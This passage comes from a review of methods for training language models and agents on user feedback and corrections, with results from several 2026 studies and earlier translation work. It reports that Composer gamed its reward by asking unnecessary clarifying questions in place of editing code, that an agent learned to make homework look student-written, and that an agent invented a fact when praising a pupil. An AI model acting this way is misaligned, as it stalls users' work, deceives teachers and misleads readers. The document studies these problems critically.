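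Tests catch bad rewrites of programs, but most writing has no such tests. So when Chen, Scheurer and colleagues applied the method to summaries, they used a language model to pick the best of five rewrites. People preferred its choice to a random one only 56% of the time. After training on 5,000 rewrites, GPT-3 produced summaries that beat human-written ones in 31.3% of comparisons, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. That difference could be due to chance.

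An agent that imitates the rewrite also learns every change in it, including changes the user never requested. If the model adds the date but also moves the lunch to noon, the agent learns both.

### Rewarding the rewrite

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, score the rewrite so that a bad one counts against itself. They want to maximise the reward of the first answer, before any feedback:

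J(π) = average of R(x₀, y), where y is drawn from π(· | x₀)

Here x₀ is the original request and R is a reward that a program or another model can calculate, such as whether a puzzle's solution is right. Training has four steps:

1. The model gives a first answer, y₀.
2. A feedback provider writes a critique of it.
3. The model reads the request, its answer and the critique, together called x₁, and writes a second answer, y₁.
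4. Training changes the probability of y₁ given x₀ alone.

The policy after feedback therefore acts as a teacher for the policy before feedback. The update is:

change in θ = α · (R(x₀, y₁) − b) · ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀)

The baseline b is the reward that counts as neither good nor bad, and a poor choice of b can stop learning. A common choice is the average reward of a group of second answers. If the critiques are so helpful that all eight second answers in a group are right, subtracting the baseline leaves each with 1 − 1 = 0, and the model learns nothing, even if its first answers are still wrong. If each second answer has a 95% chance of being right, this happens for 66% of requests. Song and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of the first answers. If two of the eight first answers were right, b is 0.25 and each correct second answer gets 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.

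The other pitfall is inverse propensity weighting. The second answer comes from a policy that has seen the critique, so an unbiased estimate needs the weight π(y₁ | x₀) / π(y₁ | x₁). As in Kojima and colleagues' experiment, small differences in the probability of each token (a word or piece of a word) multiply over a whole answer, so a few answers can dominate training. Song and colleagues dropped the weights and accepted the bias, which worked better than two ways of capping the weights and better than imitating only the correct rewrites.

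They tested the method on an eight-billion-parameter Llama model. The comparison method, GRPO, samples several answers and rewards each for how far its score exceeds the group's average. The table shows how often the model's first answer, given without feedback, was right.

| Task | Before training | GRPO on first answers | GRPO on both answers | Learning from rewrites | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
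| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8% | 37.3% | 35.2% | 80.2% | 88.0% |
| Binary Matrix | 0.1% | 12.5% | 95.0% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| Shortest Path | 3.4% | 38.5% | 38.4% | 83.0% | 90.5% |
| MATH500 | 37.6% | 52.6% | 52.3% | 54.8% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 2.5% | 5.8% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 8.3% |

Adding a second turn with critiques to GRPO training did little to improve first answers, except on Binary Matrix. A model trained this way can earn more reward just by getting better at following critiques, which doesn't help when it receives none. The last column shows another method by Song and colleagues, which also trains the model to predict the critique of its answer. The model can then learn something from every failure, and can later critique its own work.

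The researchers then replaced each critique with one sentence stating whether the answer was correct. Learning from rewrites worked much less well, which is direct evidence that critiques contain useful information beyond whether an answer is correct.

However, a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, so the small model's gains may have come partly from the large model's knowledge. The method also needs a reward for the second answer, but a person who complains about an invitation provides only the complaint.

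### Scoring the original answer in hindsight

Self-distillation learns from a correction without needing a rewrite or a separate reward. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) developed the method for programming in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* applies it to users' replies. After the user replies, the same model gets the original request again, with the reply added as a hint. It then calculates how likely it would now be to write each token of its original answer, without writing a new one. The model with the hint is called the hindsight policy, and training makes the model without the hint behave more like it.

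At one point in the answer, let π(v) be the probability of token v without the hint and h(v) its probability with the hint. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two distributions are:

divergence = Σ π(v) · log [π(v) / h(v)]

The sum runs over all possible tokens. Training holds h fixed and adjusts π to reduce the divergence. Since ∇π = π · ∇ log π, and the probabilities always add up to 1, the direction of the update is:

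Σ π(v) · log [h(v) / π(v)] · ∇ log π(v)

This is an average over the tokens the model might write, so one token sampled from the model gives an unbiased estimate. The estimate is a REINFORCE update in which token yᵢ has its own reward, called its advantage:

Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, y₁…yᵢ₋₁) − log π(yᵢ | x, y₁…yᵢ₋₁)

Here x is the conversation up to the request, o is the user's reply, and y₁…yᵢ₋₁ is the answer so far. The advantage is positive if the reply makes the token more likely and negative if the reply makes it less likely.

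In one published example, a user writes, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 70% | 80% | +0.13 |
| , | 60% | 3% | −3.00 |
| water | 80% | 60% | −0.29 |
| is | 95% | 94% | −0.01 |
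| wet | 97% | 96% | −0.01 |

Here "YES" gets a small reward, whereas a reward of −1 for the whole answer would have penalised it. Almost all of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have ended. "Is" and "wet" get almost no penalty because they naturally follow "YES, water".

The same calculation can detect the missing date in the lunch invitation. After "lunch", the hindsight policy should favour "on Friday" over "in the canteen", so "in" gets a negative advantage. But if training scores only the tokens in the answer, it penalises "in" without directly promoting "on". Scoring the alternatives as well solves this. In programming tests, Hübotter and colleagues got the best results by scoring the 100 most likely tokens at each position. Scoring one token per position did worse, and averaging the scores into a single number per answer did worse still. Averaging still beat GRPO,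 so the feedback helped even without the finer scoring.

With the full method, an eight-billion-parameter model solved 48.8% of 131 competition programming problems, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. Fine-tuning on the hindsight policy's successful rewrites reached 42.7%, which favours rescoring over imitation. But the hints often also included a correct solution from another of the model's attempts, something users seldom supply with a complaint. In a shorter comparison, error messages alone gave 39.9%, while error messages and solutions together gave 48.3%.

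### Does the advantage measure satisfaction?

The advantage comes from the model's own probabilities, so it isn't obvious that it reflects what the user wants. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* offers a proof that it does under two idealised conditions:

- **The user's replies depend on reward.** The user gives reply o with a probability proportional to p(o | x) · exp(r(x, y, o)). Here p(o | x) is how common the reply is across all answers to the request, and r(x, y, o) is the reward when the conversation continues with that reply. The latent reward r(x, y) is the average of r(x, y, o) over the user's replies.
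- **The model reasons by Bayes' rule.** The hindsight policy treats the reply as evidence about which answer came before it, so π(y | x, o) is proportional to π(y | x) · p(o | x, y).

Bayes' rule then gives π(y | x, o) / π(y | x) = p(o | x, y) / p(o | x). Substituting the first condition and averaging over the user's replies gives:

average of log [π(y | x, o) / π(y | x)] = r(x, y) − log Z(x, y)

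The left side is the advantage of the whole answer. Z(x, y) is a normalising term that makes the probabilities of the replies add up to 1.

Z depends on the answer, so it can cancel the differences in reward needed for training. Suppose the model gives answers A and B equally often. Users always reply "thanks" to A, with a reward of 10, and "wrong" to B, with a reward of −10. Each reply is twice as likely after the answer that prompts it as it is overall, so both answers have an average advantage of log 2, or about 0.69. The formula holds, but it measures how much a reply reveals about the answer rather than whether the user liked the answer.

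A real model would probably do better than this, because its prompt includes an instruction to use the reply when answering. After "wrong", it should move away from B instead of concluding that B was the answer. The method therefore depends on how well the model follows corrections, and the proof provides little information about that.

### Training on 14,000 real conversations

The researchers tested the method on WildFeedback, Shi and colleagues' selection of ChatGPT conversations that contain feedback. About 14,000 of the conversations had at least one follow-up message, which gave roughly 50,000 examples, each with a request, an answer and a reply. The table shows each model's scores before and after training. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard use a language model to judge answers, IFEval checks whether answers follow precise instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

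| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

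Qwen3-4B made the largest gain, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but lost 1.2 points on the hard prompts, which cover mathematics and coding. Qwen3-8B improved on every measure. Many of the other changes are too small to mean much. For example, Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points on IFEval is about six more correct answers out of 541 prompts.

The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 conversations chosen at random from the full WildChat collection. Its score rose by 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.6 on IFEval, but fell by 0.6 on the hard prompts. Training on random conversations therefore did little harm, but selecting conversations with feedback produced larger gains.

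To check that the model wasn't just copying ChatGPT, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on ChatGPT's answers in WildFeedback. Its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, and its MMLU-Pro score from 58.1 to 51.2. This rules out imitation alone as the cause of the gains, but the answers were a weak baseline because users had complained about many of them. Pairing each answer with a reply from a different conversation would be a stricter test of whether the content of the replies mattered.

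### Adapting to simulated users

The conference abstract for the same work leaves out these benchmark gains and emphasises personalisation. In the first personalisation test, Qwen3-4B summarised online posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual, beginner-friendly writing. After 50 interactions, its summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time, rising to more than 95% after 200. That was at least as good as describing the user's preferences in the prompt. When the researchers reversed the preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon reversed its style.

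In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. It retained the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones, which suggests that a model can learn from new corrections without forgetting what earlier ones taught it.

These simulated users were unusually easy to learn from. They were language models instructed to comment only on the stated preferences, and the same models judged the results. The judges were also told to ignore factual accuracy, so a model could win with brief, friendly answers that were wrong. The tests show that self-distillation can quickly pick up a clear and consistent style, but real users have more complicated preferences and often don't mention them.

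### When hindsight is unreliable

A model can learn from a hint only if it understands the hint. Hübotter and colleagues found that self-distillation did worse than GRPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but improved relative to GRPO as model size grew and overtook it on larger models. Mixing in GRPO's ordinary rewards helped a weak model but slightly reduced the performance of a stronger one.

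Agents that use software tools face the same problem. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) points out that feedback on an action records what happened but doesn't specify a better action, so the model has to work one out. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) recommends its method for errors that are recognisable afterwards, such as malformed commands, invented inputs and repeated calls. It does not claim to help when the model can't diagnose a failure even in retrospect.

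Training can also damage a model's ability to use hints, because the same weights produce the answer and the hindsight score. When Hübotter and colleagues let the hindsight policy change freely along with the model, accuracy peaked at 36.1% and training eventually broke down. Freezing the hindsight policy at its original weights gave 48.8%, and updating it slowly gave about 50%.

The hint may be ambiguous. In the prompt for user conversations, the model sees the request and the user's reply but not the complete original answer, so "shorter" could mean shorter than almost anything. But in the programming tests, adding the original answer made the hindsight policy more likely to repeat the original mistake and lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%.

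Old conversation logs add another source of error. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 wrote the WildChat answers, so a Qwen model trained on them learns to continue text it might never have written. Inverse propensity weighting could correct for this in principle, but the logs don't include the original models' probabilities. Rescoring an old answer with a newer model doesn't remove the mismatch because, as Song and Zheng note, the text before each token stays the same.

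The method also doesn't distinguish good corrections from bad ones. Suppose a chatbot correctly says that the Great Wall of China isn't visible from the Moon, and the user replies, "Yes, it is." If the hindsight policy defers to the user, "isn't" gets a negative advantage, and training makes the correct answer less likely. A model that readily accepts corrections learns more from good ones but is also more easily misled by bad ones. The researchers suggest adding principles for interpreting feedback to the hindsight prompt, but they haven't shown that this works.

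### Different updates for different parts of a reply

A fair correction, such as "No, Tuesday", may apply to only one user. Suppose a user says that a reply is too formal and leaves out a date they supplied. The complaint about tone may reflect one office's habits, but leaving out the date is always a mistake. Self-distillation on the whole reply pushes both changes into the model's default behaviour.

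Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, split each reply into separate points and compare each one with the original request. Their method, SLIFT, sorts the points into three types:

- **Fix.** Every fully satisfactory answer to the request would meet this point. The date is a Fix because the user had asked for an invitation to lunch on Friday.
- **Spec.** Some satisfactory answers would meet this point and others wouldn't. "Too formal" is a Spec because the request didn't mention tone.
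- **Null.** The point is unclear, unrelated or in conflict with the request, such as a sudden request for a poem.

A correction's type depends on both its wording and the user's request. If the user had asked for a casual invitation, "too formal" would be a Fix.

SLIFT then trains two small sets of additional weights on top of a frozen model. The first, the Generalist, learns the Fixes by self-distillation, with only the Fixes in the hint. A second term in its loss keeps it close to the original model where the Fixes don't require a change. The second set, the Specialist, learns from the Specs. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or writes a short instruction for improving it, which the Generalist carries out. The model learns no new behaviour from Nulls.

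Qwen3-8B classified 19.4% of the points in a set of real conversations as Fixes, 42.9% as Specs and 37.7% as Nulls. Only Fixes justify changing how the model answers everyone.

The main test used MemoryBench, a set of tasks in which a language model plays the user. The table shows average scores on new requests.

| Training method | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.2 | 49.8 |
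| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 48.6 | 49.3 |
| DPO | 47.8 | 48.4 |
| Self-distillation on whole replies | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| SLIFT, Generalist only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| SLIFT | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Self-distillation on whole replies barely helped one model and slightly harmed the other. To test whether separating the Specs from the Fixes mattered, Li and colleagues trained Ministral's Generalist on both. It scored 51.1, about the same as when they discarded the Specs, so the Specs helped only when the model could apply them selectively. The Specialist also needed examples of answers to leave alone. Without them, Ministral's IFEval score fell from 69.7 to 57.6, probably because the Specialist revised answers that already followed their instructions.

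The gains from real conversations were smaller. On requests like those in its training data, Ministral's win rate over the logged answers rose by only about one percentage point. Li and colleagues suggest that feedback quality is part of the reason. They used another language model to check whether feedback was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. This second model judged the first feedback fully usable in 97.0% of the simulated tasks but only 50.4% of the real ones. Matching the two sets by task type changed these figures only to 96.7% and 54.0%. Tests with simulated users, including the personalisation tests, therefore probably overstate how much a model would learn from real users.

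SLIFT also relies on the frozen model to sort the points correctly. A user's claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon looks like a factual correction, but it isn't a Fix under Li and colleagues' definition because a satisfactory answer wouldn't include it. The model can apply that definition only if it can already identify the claim as false and doesn't defer to the user.

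## Agents that keep training while people use them

An agent that learns online updates its weights while remaining available to users. If someone complains in the morning that it booked a train for Monday instead of Tuesday, that complaint can change the weights that produce its answers that afternoon. With periodic retraining, such as the rounds that Suhr and Artzi ran, users see no change until developers release the next version. An agent with a memory system may also behave differently by the afternoon, but only because it reads a saved note.

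Online improvement differs from periodic retraining mainly in speed. The coding agent Composer still learns in rounds, but it can get new weights every five hours, so a programmer may use several versions of it in one day. OpenClaw-RL updates its model after every 16 usable examples, which one busy user could supply in an afternoon.

### Answering, judging and training at the same time

OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that runs on the user's own computer. Wang and colleagues connect it to a language model on a remote system, which divides the work among four components:

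1. The policy server answers the user.
2. The judging server reads each answer and what happened next, then produces a score and, if possible, some hints.
3. A third component calculates how likely the original answer would have been with each hint.
4. The trainer updates the weights and passes them to the policy server.

The components run without waiting for one another, so the model can answer one message while the judge is still assessing the previous answer. The user's next message is both a new request and a reaction to the last answer. The system trains on the agent's main replies and actions but not on side tasks, such as organising the agent's memory.

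Composer's developers test new versions before releasing them, but the faster algorithm published by Wang and colleagues includes no such tests, so a bad update would go straight to the user.

### A score and a hint

The judge is a language model that scores each answer 1, 0 or −1. It can score the same answer several times and take a majority vote, so votes of −1, −1 and 0 give a final score of −1. This reduces random errors but not mistakes that the judge makes every time.

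The judge's instructions could cause one such mistake. Under them, a successful result from a software tool means the agent's action worked and deserves a positive score. If the agent books the Monday train and the booking system confirms it, a judge that applies the instructions literally gives the booking a score of 1. The agent then tells the user about the ticket, the user writes "No, Tuesday", and the agent's message gets −1. Training would reward the wrong booking and penalise the accurate report of it. More votes wouldn't change this, because every vote follows the same instructions.

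The judge also decides whether the user's reply contains information that would have improved the answer. If so, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. Suppose a user responds to the lunch invitation with "Too formal, and you missed the date. Also, will it rain on Friday?" The hint might be "Use a casual tone and include the date." The hindsight policy reads this hint instead of the full reply, so the question about rain doesn't affect the update. However, the judge can make mistakes when it writes the hint.

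An example can have a score, a hint or both. The combined loss is:

loss = w₁ · (loss from the score) + w₂ · (loss from the hint)

Wang and colleagues set both weights to 1. A bare "no" produces only a score, and the system discards replies that produce neither.

### Keeping hints from destabilising training

The judge can write up to three hints for one reply. An earlier version of OpenClaw-RL used the longest, on the assumption that it contained the most information. The later version uses the hint whose predictions overlap most with the model's own. At each position in the original answer, it lists the four tokens the model finds most likely without the hint and the four it finds most likely with it:

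overlap = number of tokens on both lists, summed over all positions

Suppose the model's four most likely first words for the lunch invitation are "Dear", "Hello", "Hi" and "Greetings". With the hint "Use a friendlier tone", they become "Hi", "Hello", "Hey" and "Dear", which keeps three of the original words. With the hint "Write it like a text message", they become "Lunch", "Hey", "Yo" and "Hi", which keeps only one. If the first hint also keeps more of the model's likely words through the rest of the answer, the system picks that hint.

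This rule exists because training adjusts only the four tokens to which the model already gives the highest probability. If a hint moves nearly all the probability to other tokens, the update lowers all four but gives little information about what should replace them. The comparison also keeps the earlier words of the original answer fixed. If that answer is a formal letter and the hint calls for a text message, the model has to score every word as part of a letter it would never have started with that hint.

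But the rule favours hints that ask for small changes. If the user wants a completely different answer, the hint that best expresses this may have the smallest overlap.

Even a well-chosen hint can change the probability of a few tokens enormously. Wang and colleagues therefore limit, or clip, the size of each correction. With π(v) and h(v) for the probability of token v without and with the hint, the advantage is:

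A(v) = w(v) · clip(log [h(v) / π(v)], −C, C)

The weight w(v) is the token's share of the total probability of the model's four most likely tokens. The clip function replaces any value below −C with −C and any value above C with C. For personal agents, C is 1. If the hint reduces the probability of "Dear" from 60% to 1%, the logarithm is −4.1, and clipping changes it to −1.

Without this limit, a few tokens can dominate the update and outweigh the scores. In one test without it, on tasks with a reward for the final outcome, the model's answers grew longer because that reward didn't penalise length. By the end, the system was cutting off half of the answers for length, compared with a fifth when the researchers used the limit. A second limit stops the update from pushing a token's probability further once it has fallen by 20% or risen by 28% since the model wrote the answer.

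### Three simulated users

Wang and colleagues simulated a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, who each gave the agent a different task. The student asked for help with maths word problems and wanted natural-sounding explanations. The teaching assistant asked for help grading the work and wanted detailed, specific comments. The teacher asked for help commenting on the work's strengths and weaknesses and wanted friendly, patient comments. All three could complain about what the agent produced but couldn't do the task themselves. For example, the teaching assistant could ask for more detail but couldn't write a sample comment.

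The table shows the average number of sessions before the agent's first reply reliably suited each user, when all three shared one model.

| Method | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Scores and hints combined | 10.3 |
| Scores only | 14.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 |
| Mem0, a memory system | 14.5 |

Scores alone were barely faster than Mem0, and hints alone took about twice as long. The hints may still have been the more informative signal. In an earlier version of the experiment, the language model that played the users also rated how well the agent's first answers suited them. After 16 updates, the rating had risen from 0.17 to 0.23 with scores only, 0.72 with hints only and 0.81 with both. Hints did far better than scores per update, but an agent that learns only from hints waits longer for each update because many replies don't contain a usable correction. This is a plausible explanation for why hints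 alone were slower, but it is unproven because the two experiments also chose hints differently.

The advantage over memory almost disappeared when each user had a separate model (15.0 sessions against 15.1), probably because each model had less data. Three users who share a model produce 16 examples about three times as fast as one user. Each had used the shared model for 10.3 sessions, or about 31 in total, compared with 45 across the three separate models.

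Sharing weights also worked because all three users could be happy with fuller explanations in a natural tone. Feedback from a fourth user who wanted one-line answers would have pushed the same weights in the opposite direction, whereas a memory system could have kept a separate note for each person.

Results varied widely between users. The student's own model took 19.2 sessions to learn the preference, while Mem0 took 13.4. The overall average of 15.0 implies that the other two users' models averaged about 12.9 sessions, compared with about 16.0 for Mem0. Memory was therefore faster for the student and weight updates were faster on average for the two graders, but three simulated users are too few to show why. Weight updates also needed much more hardware. The system used eight graphics processors, four of them for training, to serve three users.

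### Should the agent have learned the student's preference?

Wang and colleagues describe the student as not wanting the homework to look machine-written. Before training, the agent answered a problem about saving up for clothes with a displayed equation and a bold "Answer" line. Afterwards, it wrote the same calculation as a plain paragraph that could pass for a student's own work, which counted as success in the experiment.

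The published prompt for the student describes a different motive. The student may not ask the agent to make the answer look like their own work or to hide that they had help, and can only complain that an explanation is too formal, too polished or hard to understand. But a student who wanted to cheat could make the same complaints, and the agent would learn the same style from them.

A student may have a good reason to ask for plain prose, such as finding headings and bold type distracting. But a student who asks for it to pass off the agent's work as their own is deceiving a teacher who uses homework to find out what the class understands. The reward doesn't account for the teacher's interest, because the judge is instructed to assess only whether the agent fulfilled the user's intent. The simulated teacher also trains the shared model, but only by reacting to the comments the model writes,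 so the teacher can't object to how the model helped the student.

The agent should therefore learn to write plainly when asked, but not to help hide its role. User feedback alone can't teach it the difference. Developers could instruct the judge to reject corrections with a deceptive purpose, but this would catch only students who revealed that purpose. One advantage of a memory system is that someone could read and delete a saved note such as "make this look like a student wrote it". A weight update leaves no readable note, and in a shared model it could change the style of answers for people who never asked for the change.

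The teacher's preference for warmth had a less obvious side effect, as the agent met it partly by making up a fact. Before training, the agent's comment on one solution was just "Correct answer: 189 hours." Afterwards, it praised the pupil at length and called converting three weeks to 21 days "a key step many students miss", although the task included no information about what other students miss.

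### One model that reads many personas

An agent can also combine weight updates with stored notes. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method from Meta called Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). It trains one model for everyone but gives it a short summary of each user's preferences, called a persona, based on their earlier conversations.

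RLHI has two versions. In the first, the model rewrites its answer based on a user's follow-up, such as "Could you provide more details?" DPO then trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original, with the user's persona in the prompt. The second version handles requests that received no feedback. The model generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona selects the best and worst for DPO.

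Despite its name, RLHI learned from logged conversations rather than live users. Jin and colleagues took users' messages from the WildChat logs and had an eight-billion-parameter Llama model write new answers to them. A language model then judged how often the trained model's answers beat ChatGPT's original ones on conversations left out of training.

| Model | Without persona | With persona |
|---|---|---|
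| Before training | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Trained on rewrites made with the feedback | 52.0% | 54.9% |

The persona didn't help the original model, but it added 2.9 points once the model had trained on rewrites made with feedback, so a stored note is more useful to a model that has learned how to apply it.

To measure how much the users' feedback contributed, the researchers had the model answer again without seeing its first answer or the user's reaction (middle row). Without personas, answering again accounted for 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained, and the feedback added only 5.7.

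Much of the gain also depended on a filter that used reward models to remove poor training examples, including rewrites that scored below the original answer. Training on rewrites improved the win rate by more than 20 points with the filter, but by only 2.5 without it. Jin and colleagues found that the logs contained low-quality requests, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. A live system would receive the same kinds of messages and have to filter them before each update.

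RLHI also produced a better model when it used conversations from 1,268 users than when it used a similar amount of data from only ten. Jin and colleagues expect large further gains from training on live conversations, but they haven't tested this.

### Live training at Cursor

Cursor, the company behind Composer, provides the clearest commercial examples of training on users' live reactions. Its code-suggestion model, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson and colleagues report that releasing a new version of Tab and collecting the data for the next update takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The model trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

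Each update to Composer uses billions of tokens from user interactions. Cursor says it needs large batches because users' reactions are a noisy signal, even when they are reactions to the current version of the model. This makes it very hard to train a separate model for every user. OpenClaw-RL could learn from 16 examples at a time partly because its simulated users had simple, consistent preferences. As a compromise, Cursor is exploring ways to adapt Composer to particular organisations or types of work.

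Jackson and colleagues argue in their account of Composer that live training makes it harder for a model to exploit its reward undetected, because real users want their work done and will notice if it isn't. One of their examples suggests that users aren't always enough to catch the problem. Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it didn't write, and users can't easily tell an unnecessary question from a sensible one. The developers discovered the problem by monitoring how often Composer edited code, then changed the reward.

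Live feedback may become rarer as agents take on longer tasks. Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour of suggesting an edit, but an agent working in the background might not get one for several hours. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be clearer, since the user will judge a complete result. But it will be harder to tell which of the agent's many actions caused a failure.

Hints can help with that problem. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a training run that used hints to correct only the step that went wrong. If the model tried to use a tool that didn't exist, for example, the hint listed the available tools, and self-distillation changed the model's predictions for that step. This is similar to the hint-based part of OpenClaw-RL, but the feedback in this example came from an error message during training, not from a customer's complaint.

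### Permission to train

Other companies' policies give less detail about how they use people's reactions. Barrett (2026) reports in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* that the companies behind most major chatbots train on consumers' conversations by default, though people can opt out. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* confirms this for ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent. But a company could train on these conversations months later rather than live, and it could do so without treating users' reactions as rewards.

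It is unclear whether OpenAI's Dots, always-on personal agents, learn from users' live reactions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Custom Rules that let users set their preferences. An agent can follow such rules without changing its weights, so a Dot that adapts to its user isn't necessarily training on what the user says.

In *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You*, Booth (2026) examined the internal instructions of Muse, Meta's personal agent, and found that it maintains continuously updated files on users and their contacts, including people who don't use Muse. It also shares anonymised insights across its system, so what it learns from one person could affect how it treats others without any weight update. In *Meta’s Muse AI agent is a commercial surveillance network*, a highly critical commentary, Walsh (2026) says that Meta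 uses people's interactions with Muse for AI training by default. Even if that is true, it doesn't establish that Muse is trained on them while people use it.

Withdrawing consent is harder when an agent learns by updating its weights than when it keeps notes. A company can delete a note about one person, but it can't simply delete that person's influence from weights trained on many people's conversations. OpenAI's opt-out applies to new conversations, so it doesn't reverse training that has already happened. Jackson and colleagues don't discuss consent in either of their accounts of live training at Cursor. Wang and colleagues acknowledge privacy and the risk of deliberate poisoning as limitations of OpenClaw-RL. Their assistant runs on the user's own computer, but it still has to send conversations to the server that trains the model.

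## Missing, mistaken and biased feedback

Users can unintentionally mislead an agent through four kinds of faults in their feedback, and collecting more data corrects only some of them.

| Fault | Example | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | A user who is happy with a booking presses thumbs-down by accident | Averages out |
| Shared error | Many users wrongly believe that children travel free, and object when the agent charges for a child | Makes the agent surer of the wrong answer |
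| Selective silence | People with the wrong ticket complain, while people with the right one close the app | Gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number |
| Misplaced credit | The agent books the wrong train and then a good hotel, and the user's "that's wrong" lands on the hotel | Averages out only if stray complaints fall equally on good and bad actions |

Random error is the mildest of these problems. If rewards are +1 or −1 and users flip a share e of them by accident, the observed average is (1 − 2e) times the true average. With e = 20%, every difference between two answers shrinks to 60% of its real size, but the better answer still has the higher average. The agent needs at least 1 ÷ 0.6², or about 2.8, times as many reactions to be equally sure which answer is better. Averaging doesn't correct individual labels, though, so a fifth of them stay wrong. This matters for fine-tuning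 on good examples, which trains the agent to copy every answer that is kept.

Missing feedback is more misleading when satisfied and dissatisfied users respond at different rates. Suppose an answer satisfies 80% of users, but only 2% of the satisfied users react, compared with 20% of the dissatisfied ones. Out of 1,000 users, 16 send praise and 40 complain, so the answer appears to satisfy only 29%. Adding more users would not correct this estimate if the response rates stayed the same.

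This needn't spoil training if users stay silent in the same pattern on every task. An answer that satisfies 60% of users would appear to satisfy 13%, so it would still rank below the first answer. But if it belongs to a task where only 5% of dissatisfied users complain, it would appear to satisfy 38% and would rank above the first answer despite being worse.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulates this problem with feedback rates that depend on the topic and on how the user feels. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical model reduced the error to 4 to 13 points by estimating the feedback rate for each topic, then weighting topics by how often people raised them. The model needed prior information about how the feedback channel behaves.

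### Early lessons from translation

Machine translation researchers encountered several of these faults before chatbots were common. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) studied 148,000 star ratings that eBay customers gave to product titles translated from English into Spanish. When three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, their average ratings did not correlate with the customers'. Customers gave one translated title for bean seeds a single star, while the annotators gave it 4.66. The annotators also barely agreed with one another (kappa 0.12), so the titles were hard to rate even for people making an effort.

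The researchers then trained one translation system on the ratings and another on the same ratings shuffled at random among the translations. The real ratings helped no more than the shuffled ones. Both systems scored 28.19 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, while the system trained on neither scored 28.38.

Training on only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.35, but the improvement came from seeing product titles, regardless of how customers rated the translations. Training on a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and training on every translation gave 34.47.

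Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues suspected that some customers were rating the photo, the product or the purchase instead of the translation. They had more success using searches as feedback. If someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the system earned a reward for each word of the title that matched the search. A measure of how well the translations kept customers' search words rose to 68%, from 63% when training on the same titles without these rewards. But the training aimed directly at that measure, and BLEU rose by only 0.13.

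Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, collected ratings under better conditions. Sixteen students rated 800 translations of sentences from TED talks on a five-point scale, and 14 compared translations in pairs. Agreement between raters was low for both tasks, at 0.23 and 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Raters who judged the same item twice didn't agree well with themselves either (0.40 and 0.51).

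Part of the disagreement came from raters' habits in using the scale. One person may give only twos and threes, and another only fours and fives. Subtracting each rater's average and dividing by their spread turns the strict rater's three and the generous rater's five into the same score. This adjustment raised agreement on the five-point scale to 0.28, and keeping only the eight most self-consistent raters raised it to 0.51.

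A reward model trained on these imperfect ratings still improved the translation system from 27.0 to 28.1 BLEU. Error-free simulated ratings of the same translations gave 28.2, so the students' mistakes lowered the score by only 0.1. An unlimited supply of error-free rewards gave 32.5, which suggests that the shortage of ratings limited the system far more than the errors in them did.

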